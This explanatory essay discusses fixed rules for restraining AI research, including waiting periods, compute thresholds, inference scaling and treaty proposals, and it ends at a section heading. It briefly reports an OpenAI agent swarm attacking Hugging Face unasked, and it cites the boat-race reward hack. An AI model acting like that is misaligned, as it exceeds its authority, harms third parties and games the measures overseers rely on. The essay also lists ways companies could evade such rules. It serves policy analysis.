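# Fixed Rules Restraining AI Research: How They Go Out of Date, How They Are Gamed, and How They Can Be Revised

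## What is a fixed restraint rule on AI research, and why choose one over case-by-case judgement?

A fixed restraint rule on AI research is set in advance and forbids, caps or slows some kind of research or training. Companies, researchers and legislators proposed several such rules in 2026, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and the people checking those systems wanted more time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted one for itself that November. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier (the most capable current systems), it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on later ones.

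Suppose training ends on a Monday, and on Wednesday a team wants to use the new model to search the next model's training data for examples that would teach it to deceive. The search would make the next model safer, but the rule, read plainly, forbids it because it would also further that model's development. Anthropic could add an exception for safety work, but exceptions could make the rule too complex or too easy to game. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests a similar limit of about nine months, favours exempting testing, safety research and monitoring, but would give up the exemptions if they caused either problem.

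Case-by-case judgement means weighing the expected risks and benefits of each project as it comes up. Anyone deciding that way would let the team go ahead on the Wednesday. Anyone defending the 14-day rule therefore has to explain why a company should bind itself to an answer it can see is wrong in a particular case. Legal theorists have worked on this question for decades, and most of their answers also apply to AI research.

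### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when their content is decided. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards: An Economic Analysis* (1992), used the example of speeding. A legislature that bans driving above 55 miles per hour decides in advance what drivers may do, so a court only has to determine how fast the car was going. If the legislature instead bans driving at an excessive speed, the court must also decide afterwards whether that speed was excessive. Case-by-case judgement is looser still, because the decider can weigh whatever seems to matter instead of being tied to one named criterion.

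*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between rules and standards to AI, calling standards "principles". Its example of a principle is that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, and its example of a rule is that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a particular written protocol. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and a regulator can choose a different point on it for each requirement.

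Rules nearly always name something other than what their makers care about. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Its purpose might be pedestrian safety, clean air, quiet, or some mixture that nobody could spell out in full. "Vehicle" is a proxy, something people can recognise or measure that stands in for the harm. Hart himself used the example to show that a word has a core of settled meaning (a car is a vehicle) and a penumbra of doubtful cases, such as bicycles and toy cars. But a rule can also go wrong when its words are clear. If the park's managers only want to keep diesel fumes away from visitors, the rule still excludes electric cars, which are clearly vehicles but emit no diesel fumes.

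Frederick Schauer, another philosopher of law, provided terms for this second kind of trouble in 1991. A rule is over-inclusive when it prohibits conduct that its purpose would allow, as with the electric car. It is under-inclusive when it leaves out conduct that its purpose would cover. If the managers wanted to stop loud music, for example, a ban on vehicles would do nothing about a loudspeaker on a picnic blanket. Anthropic's waiting period is over-inclusive because it applies to the Wednesday search for deceptive training data. It is also under-inclusive because it ends on the fifteenth day even if the tests of the past fortnight went badly, leaving only another policy or somebody's judgement to keep the model away from work on its successor.

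Schauer did not think this made rules a mistake. A speed limit of 55 forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely. He also held that a rule works only if people obey it in some cases where its purpose alone would favour breaking it. A laboratory that ignored the 14-day limit whenever it seemed pointless would be using case-by-case judgement, with the limit as a rule of thumb.

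Some inaccuracy is therefore normal in a rule, but it is hard to tell when there is too much. *The governance misspecification problem*, a law article on rules for new technologies, proposes a test, under which a rule is misspecified if its effects, once officials have interpreted and enforced it, fail to carry out its purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming that racing well would earn them. The program scored more by circling to collect the same bonuses over and over, hitting other boats and catching fire, and it never finished the course. Winning the race corresponds to a rule's purpose, and the points correspond to its wording. Clever people with a strong interest in a rule's wording can likewise satisfy it without serving its purpose.

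A rule can also be misspecified without anyone trying to game it. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011. *The governance misspecification problem* recounts that the law's definition of an autonomous vehicle covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Commentators noticed soon after, and the legislature repealed the law and wrote a narrower one. Over-inclusive rules tend to come to light because the people they wrongly cover complain, whereas a company that benefits from a gap in a rule has good reason to keep quiet about it. This is one reason to worry more about under-inclusion when a rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

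### What rules cost

Kaplow compared rules and standards by how much work each takes and when. A rule is hard to write, because someone has to study the danger and settle on a number before any case arises, but it is then easy to apply. People can also learn more easily what a rule requires, so more of them comply. With a standard, the work comes later and has to be repeated, since every driver has to guess what speed a court would call excessive and every court has to decide.

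A little algebra shows what follows. Let D be the extra cost of drafting a rule instead of a standard, s the saving each time somebody applies it, and n the number of times it comes up before it needs redrafting. The rule is cheaper overall when

n × s > D.

Speeding comes up millions of times in much the same form, so n is enormous and a number wins easily. For conduct that is rare and takes a different form each time, the legislature would pay to settle questions that may never arise, and a standard does better. The speed at which the subject changes enters through the same n. A rule that stays fit for twenty years at a hundred cases a year spreads its drafting cost over 2,000 cases, but if technology outruns it in two years there are only 200 to spread it over. (If nobody redrafts it, the cost turns up as wrong decisions instead.)

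This rough calculation favours a standard for training frontier models, because only a handful of companies train them, each does so a few times a year, and the projects differ a good deal. For the use of models inside research, it favours a fixed rule, because engineers use them all day, too often for a committee to weigh the risks and benefits of every request. The case for an age limit like Anthropic's is therefore stronger than the case for a ceiling on the size of training runs, though rapid change in the field weakens both.

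Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with high-level principles, closely monitor how developers comply, build up the regulator's expertise, and move towards rules as knowledge settles. They say this advice rests on assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at assessing what a company does than at prescribing it in detail. They add that someone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules.

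Much of their argument concerns safety practices, such as how to test a model or secure it against theft, where a rule written too early would keep a bad method in use. A restraint rule requires less knowledge. A regulator can count 14 days without knowing how to test for deception, but it still needs some reason to believe that 14 days is a useful number, and the poor understanding of the risks makes that hard to judge.

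### Who does the judging

The cost comparison also assumes that whoever applies a standard does so honestly. In AI research, the company that hopes to gain from a project is the first to judge it, and knows far more about it than anyone outside.

Competition makes the company's judgement worse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry whose leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might become necessary, but in which no laboratory could slow down alone without falling behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, yet each does better for itself by racing, whatever the other does. Under case-by-case judgement, a manager who weighs one more experiment in good faith will usually approve it, because it adds only a little risk and holding it back helps a rival. After many such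 approvals, the company has not slowed down at all. A fixed rule lets the company decide once, before it has a particular experiment it wants to run.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation with a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's self-imposed period is less than a quarter as long, as the dilemma would lead one to expect. The difference need not be hypocrisy, since a law would also hold back Anthropic's competitors and a private promise does not. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as conceding that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". thezvi goes further and doubts whether anyone could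 specify a mandatory risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

Rules are also easier to verify. An inspector can establish when a model finished training, or which model a researcher used on a given day, much more easily than whether the researcher's manager weighed the risks sensibly. AI Futures Project considers this the main advantage of quantitative limits. It adds that a limit on compute (the processing work that training and running a model requires) applies equally to every frontier company, so a government cannot easily use it to punish a firm it dislikes. An official might take a bribe to overlook a breach, but the breach would still be on record for somebody else to find, whereas if an assessor deliberately biases a risk estimate, nobody can prove it.

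The advantage is real but easy to overstate, because enforcing a fixed rule can still require judgement. To enforce an age limit, auditors would have to look at what an older or newer model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks this "seems doable with some iteration", which is a fair assessment.

A fixed rule also lets rivals check each other's compliance, which they need to do if each will hold back only when the others do. If a company promises to proceed only when the benefits outweigh the risks, its competitors can't check whether it has kept its word, because almost any behaviour would be consistent with that promise. But a competitor, or an inspector whom both trust, can catch the company breaking a promise to wait 14 days.

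American AI companies cannot simply promise one another to slow down, because of a fixed rule in antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts apply it in two ways. Under the rule of reason, which is in substance a standard, the court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But some kinds of agreement, including those whose only purpose is to limit output, are illegal per se, and the court does no weighing. The per se rule spares courts long inquiries into cartels that hardly ever have a good excuse. A judge could see a pact to slow down AI as a limit on output, and Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. If so, the per se rule is over-inclusive in the way Schauer described, and the companies would need the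 government to set the pace or grant an exemption.

### Goodhart's law

The same feature that makes a rule easy to check also exposes it to Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. It obscures the fact that the measure may stay accurate while its relation to what the authorities cared about collapses.

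For years, developers who wanted a more capable AI model generally used more compute to train it, because that reliably worked. An observer could therefore use training compute to estimate a model's capability and some of its danger. If a government caps compute, developers who still want capable models will look for other ways to build them. Auditors can still measure compute as exactly as before, but it is a poorer guide to danger because the cap has given developers a reason to stop relying on compute as they did.

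Goodhart's law raises a different problem from Schauer's. A speed limit is over- and under-inclusive from the day it comes into force, even if no driver responds to it, whereas Goodhart's law concerns the further errors that appear because people do respond. The law describes a tendency, and how quickly a proxy fails depends on how cheaply developers can get around it. A proxy that is very expensive to get around may hold up for years. *The governance misspecification problem* recommends that lawmakers state openly when a rule relies on a proxy, so that officials do not come to treat control of the proxy as the goal. This helps officials but does little to stop developers from getting around the proxy.

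### The rules proposed in 2026

These questions became practical in the summer of 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. Pacing here means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable systems without necessarily halting it. The Next Web, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, counted 1,134 signatories at the launch, including Amodei. They said the world lacked the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter did not propose a rule, and Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague.

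In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down on the grounds that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators with the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. He believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added "speed limits" on AI's improvement of itself to a list of principles for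 legislation, but still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. By contrast, Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in about a week after the July letter and calls them tentative. They cover the main kinds of rule now under discussion:

- A pause stops companies from improving their frontier models at all for a time.
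- Compute floors oblige a company to spend a minimum share of its compute on named uses, for example 70 per cent on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes.
- An age limit allows AI research to use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- A risk ceiling requires each company to stay below a set level of danger, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as outside assessors estimate it.

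AI Futures Project describes the pause, the floors and the age limit as "imperfect proxies" for the real aim of lowering the risk. It considers the risk ceiling the ideal if done well. The ceiling is written as a numerical rule, but the number comes from an assessor's judgement, so most of the objections to case-by-case judgement also apply to it.

### Four ways to fail

Restraint rules go wrong in several ways that critics often run together. Anthropic's 14 days can serve to separate them, with invented cases.

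The waiting period starts when training ends. If the company moved to a method in which a model keeps learning indefinitely, the waiting period would never start. This is a missed category, which occurs when research moves from the technical approach the rule describes to another, even if nobody intended it.

Relabelling requires a deliberate, or at least convenient, misdescription. For example, if the rule exempts safety research, a team working on a more capable successor might log its project as a reliability study. The rule's terms still fit the technology, and an inspector who knew what the project was would know that the rule covers it.

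A company can also follow the rule and log everything truthfully, yet still defeat the rule's purpose. It might spend the fortnight preparing several hundred experiments and start them all on the morning of the fifteenth day.

The last failure is that a rule can stay the same after the risk has changed, even when every company obeys it in good faith. Fourteen days might be about right when evaluators need ten to test a model. If later models take three months to test, 14 days protects very little, and if better tools cut testing to an afternoon, the rule delays useful research for no reason. The limit stays at 14 days until somebody with the authority to change it notices and acts.

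## How does a rule written for one technical approach miss the next?

In 1992 American record companies feared digital audio tape. A cassette copied from another cassette sounded worse than the original, but a digital copy sounded the same, and so did a copy of the copy. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which required makers of digital audio recorders to build in a system that blocked copies of copies and to pay a royalty on the recorders and blank tapes they sold.

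The Act applied to devices whose primary purpose was recording digital music for private use. A computer has many purposes, so the Act did not cover it. This hardly mattered in 1992, when a typical hard drive had room for perhaps ten minutes of uncompressed CD sound. By 1998 drives were far larger, the MP3 format had shrunk the files, and Diamond Multimedia was selling the Rio, a pocket player that took its music from a computer. The record companies sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Rio was not a recorder under the Act, because it copied from a hard drive, and a hard drive full of programs and documents was not a "digital musical recording". The judges granted that manufacturers might now avoid the Act by passing music through a computer, but thought Congress had left that gap on purpose.

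Congress had deliberately left computers out of the Act, but it had not foreseen that people would keep their music on them. People bought computers for other reasons, not to evade the Act, and then began using them to copy music at home. The Act continued to regulate a kind of recorder that few households owned.

Training compute thresholds, the best-known fixed rules on AI development, can fail in the same way. Rule-makers chose what to count based on how developers built models at the time.

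### Why training compute seemed the right thing to count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this rule with President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. California's AI safety law also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

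These laws use training compute to decide which models deserve attention, but none of them forbids a training run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until it can be made safe.

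Training compute was a fair guide to capability while most of it went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. A common approximation for the compute this takes is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European line. Raising N and D together made models better at nearly everything, and by amounts that researchers could roughly forecast. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, wrote in an article with policy writers from Google DeepMind that pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU was drafting its Act.

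A developer also has to decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities than its training compute, but nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before the model is trained. That left them few alternatives to a compute limit for a ban that has to take effect before training.

### Compute that the total misses or misjudges

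Epoch AI makes three objections to a threshold that simply adds up the compute used in pre-training and in post-training, the further training that refines a pre-trained model. One FLOP can add far more capability than another. Developers also spend compute on methods that the total leaves out. And a model's capabilities in use depend partly on the tools around it.

Reasoning training is Epoch AI's main example of how the same amount of compute can improve a model by very different amounts. The developer gives a pre-trained model hard problems, often ones with checkable answers, and adjusts it to favour the chains of reasoning that solve them. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model it thinks OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent, and the score on the hardest level of a mathematics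 test called MATH rose from 50 to 95 per cent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Some of the gain came from letting o1 use more compute on each answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Even so, an official who tracked only total training compute would probably have seen it rise by less than a tenth, and would have had no warning of the gain.

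These returns may not last as developers use more compute for reasoning training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on this stage of Grok 4 as on pre-training, roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, without a large improvement. If that is typical, the threshold works worst early on, when developers get a jump in capability from little additional compute. Further gains would require much more compute, which would take developers over the threshold anyway.

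Distillation can leave some of the compute behind a model out of its total. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI says that current policies typically count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher, although much of the student's ability comes from the teacher. An official could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but a teacher can have dozens of students, and the full amount would then be added to each one's total, however weak the student was.

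Similar accounting problems arise when one model writes training data for another. The European rules count the compute used to generate that data and the Biden order did not, so the same project could have had a different total under each. Neither approach accounts for the capability a model gains from tools. Anthropic made Claude a much stronger programmer by building Claude Code, which gives the model access to external tools and databases. This took design work but no additional training compute.

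According to Epoch AI, governments could lower the threshold from time to time if the only change were that developers needed less pre-training for the same result. That won't work when capability comes from a different mixture of methods, because nobody knows how much each method contributes or how the methods interact. Any new threshold would be a guess, since the amount of pre-training would no longer indicate capability as it once did.

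### Inference in deployment and inference in training

Developers can improve a trained model's performance by letting it use more compute when it runs, a stage called inference. The model might write out a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem a thousand times and submit the best attempt. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the effect on governance depends on whether developers use this extra inference compute to serve customers or to train the next model.

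In deployment, the danger to a threshold is substitution. Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. His earlier version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), contains the rule of thumb behind this. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference

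Ten thousand is four orders of magnitude, so the exponent rises from 24 to 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8, which makes the model's effective training compute nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. A model trained with compute well below both the European and Californian thresholds would therefore perform like one far above them.

The substitution is expensive because the developer or customer pays for it with every answer. At 10,000 times the compute, an answer that used to cost a cent costs 100 dollars. That price is too high for ordinary chat, but not for someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as a weapon design or an idea for a better training method.

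When developers use the extra inference in training, the trained model keeps the gain without repeating that inference each time it runs. Ord describes how this worked in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The researchers began with a model that judged moves quickly, by something like intuition. They strengthened it with a search procedure that consulted the model thousands of times to look ahead, and had two copies of the strengthened player play 25,000 games against each other. They then trained the model to reach the same judgements without searching. They put the improved model back into the search, which made the player stronger still, and repeated the cycle. Within 72 hours the program was winning by 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days the model played at professional level even with the search switched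 off.

Nobody knows whether language models can improve in the same way. Much of what people want from a language model can't be tested as clearly as who won a game of Go, and Ord sees the lack of any public success as a reason for doubt. If the method did work, its compute would count toward the European total, so the model would cross the threshold. Ord worries about the timing, because he reads the duties as beginning only when the company puts the model on the EU market, and the company could improve it privately for months before then. Lawyers disagree about this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo which finds that the Act also covers systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, though nobody has worked out what that would require in practice.

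Ansari also lists the European, American and British regimes and marks each as not covering inference. This is correct for the criteria that bring a model under the rules. But Ord points out that under the EU's Code of Practice, which details what the Act requires of the most advanced models, developers should take inference compute into account. Inference therefore affects how a developer must assess a model once it has passed the threshold.

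In *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, Caparelli Piochi treats DeepSeek-R1 as proof that the problem already exists. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained R1 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, and R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can reach the frontier, but weaker evidence that inference compute made the difference, because R1 also benefited from reasoning training and an efficient design, and OpenAI has not published how much compute o1 took.

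Caparelli Piochi identifies two further gaps. Safety tests at one inference budget are weak evidence of how a model will behave when its developer later runs it with a larger one, and outside auditors often cannot see a model's reasoning, or cannot trust that what they see reflects how it reached its answer. Agents make both problems worse, since a single task can involve hundreds of calls to the model. He proposes that developers declare the largest inference budget they allow, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep logs of reasoning in high-risk uses. These rules are sensible for a model that a company runs on its own computers, but they do much less once the company has published the model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone can then run it with a budget larger than the one declared. Caparelli Piochi also says that the rules do not cover distillation.

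### How much of the threshold survives

Ord became less pessimistic about training compute thresholds during 2025. In February he wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach. By October he had concluded that governments did not need to abandon the thresholds, because extensively trained models also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still be the ones that used the most compute.

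Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this with published benchmark results. He did the work during a fellowship with MIRI's governance team, though the conclusions are his own. He grouped models by training compute and by how many tokens they generated during a test, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. In every half-year he examined, scores rose with more tokens and then flattened. At any given number of tokens, models trained with more compute scored higher.

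Ruiloba Portilla also estimated how much inference it takes to replace training. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is nearer 1.2. An extra order of magnitude of inference replaces about 0.7 of an order of magnitude of training on the higher figure, and almost 0.9 on the lower. Either rate is close to Ord's or slightly more favourable to inference, so the data do not show that Ord's rate was too favourable to inference. If Ord's example fails, it is because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP stops improving long before its inference has been multiplied by 10,000.

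The evidence for such a plateau is suggestive at best. The averages mix different models, so a flat curve may partly reflect which models generated very long answers. Ruiloba Portilla did not measure repeated sampling, a natural way to use an enormous budget, in which a developer generates many attempts and filters them. He also found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked had generally risen over time.

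Two models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. The larger one used about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. It also gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on an easier test. Two models are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that on hard problems, which most of the feared capabilities involve, more inference is a poor substitute for more training.

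How much this matters depends on how a government uses the threshold. Ansari calls training compute a useful "pre-screen" that is insufficient on its own. Epoch AI largely agrees, and values compute because officials can audit it and compare it across companies. A pre-screen can be useful despite a fair number of mistakes if another check catches them. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, regulators can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

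A ceiling like the one in the MIRI treaty leaves less room for error. If a dangerous model falls below it, the company will have trained the model before a test reveals the danger. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that no one could then prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

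Ord considers applying the rule to any model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and to any above, say, 10²⁴ that has had post-training for heavy use of inference. This would cover models like R1. But an inspector would have to decide what counts as such post-training, and Ord admits that this would blur the clear lines that make thresholds workable.

### What happens when methods improve

A plateau limits what one generation of models can do. It is no protection against algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor r every year, then a model that needs C₀ today will need

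C₀ ÷ rᵗ

after t years. Barnett reports estimates of r from 3 to 60. Suppose a particular capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today. At 3 times a year, after two years it takes 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still slightly above the European threshold. At 60 times a year it takes 10²⁶ ÷ 3,600, or about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is far below every threshold in force.

The MIRI treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip, without monitoring. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that they could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that speed, the run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take an impractical 22 years or so, but the run of 2.8 × 10²² FLOP would take under three weeks.

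This calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, that it is as fast for the capability in question as for whatever the researchers measured, and that the people with the 16 chips know the best methods and have suitable data. Each assumption is doubtful. Progress comes partly in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the slower rate. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so outsiders would lag behind the trend.

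Barnett does not explain why the estimates of r differ so much, but they probably measure different things. Measuring how much compute it takes to predict text to a given accuracy largely misses the gains from reasoning training, which scores on difficult tests include. Distillation may widen the gap, because a student model looks much more efficient if the researcher leaves out the teacher's compute. Results of this kind can also depend heavily on a few models. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of running a set of benchmarks was falling by a median factor of 73 a year and a weighted average factor of about 32,000 a year. He got a factor of 27 a year after removing one group of results that o1's high cost had distorted. Those figures are for cost, which also falls as chips improve, but they are a reason to be suspicious of any single rate.

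There is disagreement even about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Barnett wants governments to lower it as methods improve, because the same number of FLOP will produce a more dangerous model. Ansari reports that Alexander Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because the compute used to train frontier models has been doubling about every six months and a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Both proposals make sense, for different purposes. A government that wants to watch only the few leading models should raise the threshold as those models grow, or it will cover too many others. A government that wants to prevent anyone from building a model above a certain level of danger should lower it, or it will miss dangerous models trained with less compute.

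Distributed training makes compute harder to find, though it doesn't change the relation between compute and capability. Developers have usually trained large models in one place because the chips must exchange data constantly, and a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide. Researchers at frontier companies and elsewhere are publishing methods that need much less communication. If these become good enough, somebody could do a forbidden training run on many small, legal clusters. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, shrinking the largest permitted cluster, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each of these makes the rule more intrusive, and smaller clusters are harder to find.

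### Restricting the research that erodes the threshold

If better methods undermine a ceiling on compute, a government could restrict work on them. Scher and colleagues propose this reluctantly, calling restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. Barnett, one of the colleagues, argues that any restraint that had to last more than a few months would probably need some such restriction.

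Their draft treaty restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs. It also lists distributed training, advances in making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. An international technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must stop. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it does not advance general capabilities.

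The draft adds a whitelist for training runs above 10²² FLOP, which may use only techniques that the technical body has approved. This is the strongest part of the repair, because it makes unanticipated methods illegal until they are approved, whereas a ban covers only what its drafters thought to describe. The rule's mistakes will then mostly be banning too much, and frustrated researchers will report them. But the list applies only above 10²² FLOP, and algorithmic progress also reduces the compute a model needs. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would fall below the threshold in a little over four years if that requirement shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, and in less than 14 months if it shrinks by a factor of 60.

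Below 10²² FLOP, the treaty has to rely on its description of restricted research, which can also go out of date. Inference scaling already fits that description poorly. The category it names concerns training methods, and elsewhere the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. A better way of searching through a model's answers might raise capability a great deal without changing any parameters. The commentary says the prohibition should cover advances in inference algorithms, but the draft's definitions do not yet cover them.

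Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement prohibiting only machine learning might push researchers towards new approaches that do not technically meet the definition. They therefore define AI very broadly, though they concede that the definition may be too broad. They also let the technical body restrict other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if these begin to look dangerous.

"Research that would materially advance toward superintelligence" covers any technique anyone might invent, because it describes the result rather than the technique. But an inspector can't count such research the way he can count FLOP. The drafters have supported a rule, the FLOP ceiling, with a standard that requires the judgement the ceiling was supposed to avoid.

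The judgement would often come too early to be reliable. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation. An official who reviewed the project beforehand could reasonably have classed it as work on a specific application and let it proceed. By the time its wider importance was clear, the paper was public. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse for this sort of reason. Governments can dismantle a data centre but can't make researchers forget a method.

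Enforcement would depend on keeping track of people. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work, placing auditors inside high-risk organisations and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are few people to track. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and say that the number critical to frontier development is commonly thought to be in the hundreds. If several dozen of them stopped publishing and moved to the same city, an intelligence agency would probably notice. Scher and colleagues are less confident about small groups working on alternatives to current methods with ordinary hardware.

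Automated research removes most of these signs. An AI system that can do a researcher's work has no employment record and never changes jobs, and an inspector who interviewed it would have little reason to trust its answers. Barnett accepts that limits aimed at human researchers would be far less effective against such a system. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single copy runs on a cluster of a few chips, which could be small enough to escape monitoring. The system would still have to test its ideas, but the draft would let it run experiments below 10²² FLOP without approval.

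The draft treaty depends on action before this point. It left the use of existing models largely free, on the grounds that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. Thirteen months later, Amodei was arguing that this had changed. If he is right, the treaty's category of restricted research may still describe the right work, but its enforcement is aimed at people, and AI systems now do some of that work.

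Barnett proposes monitoring inference as well, either by detecting forbidden uses or by checking that chips run only approved models. Checking which model is running is closer to a fixed rule and needs less judgement, but it works only if officials know which models can do AI research. They would have to revise their list whenever somebody found a way to make an old model more capable. Detecting forbidden uses requires no list, but an inspector who found a model writing code would have to work out what the code was for.

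## Can safety research be told apart from capability research?

Suppose the inspector finds that the code trains a model to catch mistakes in its own reasoning. A model that does this is less likely to mislead the people who rely on it, and it is also better at mathematics, programming and AI research. Under several of the rules proposed in 2026, somebody would have to decide whether such a project is safety research. If they decided that it is, an age limit that exempts safety research would let the project use the newest model, and a compute floor would count it towards the company's quota.

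*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for AI Safety, was the first large attempt to answer such questions by measurement. It examined safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or resistance to misuse, to find out how often a model scores well on them simply because it is more capable. When that happens, a developer can present a gain in capability as progress in safety, which is what the title means.

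### How Ren and colleagues measured the overlap

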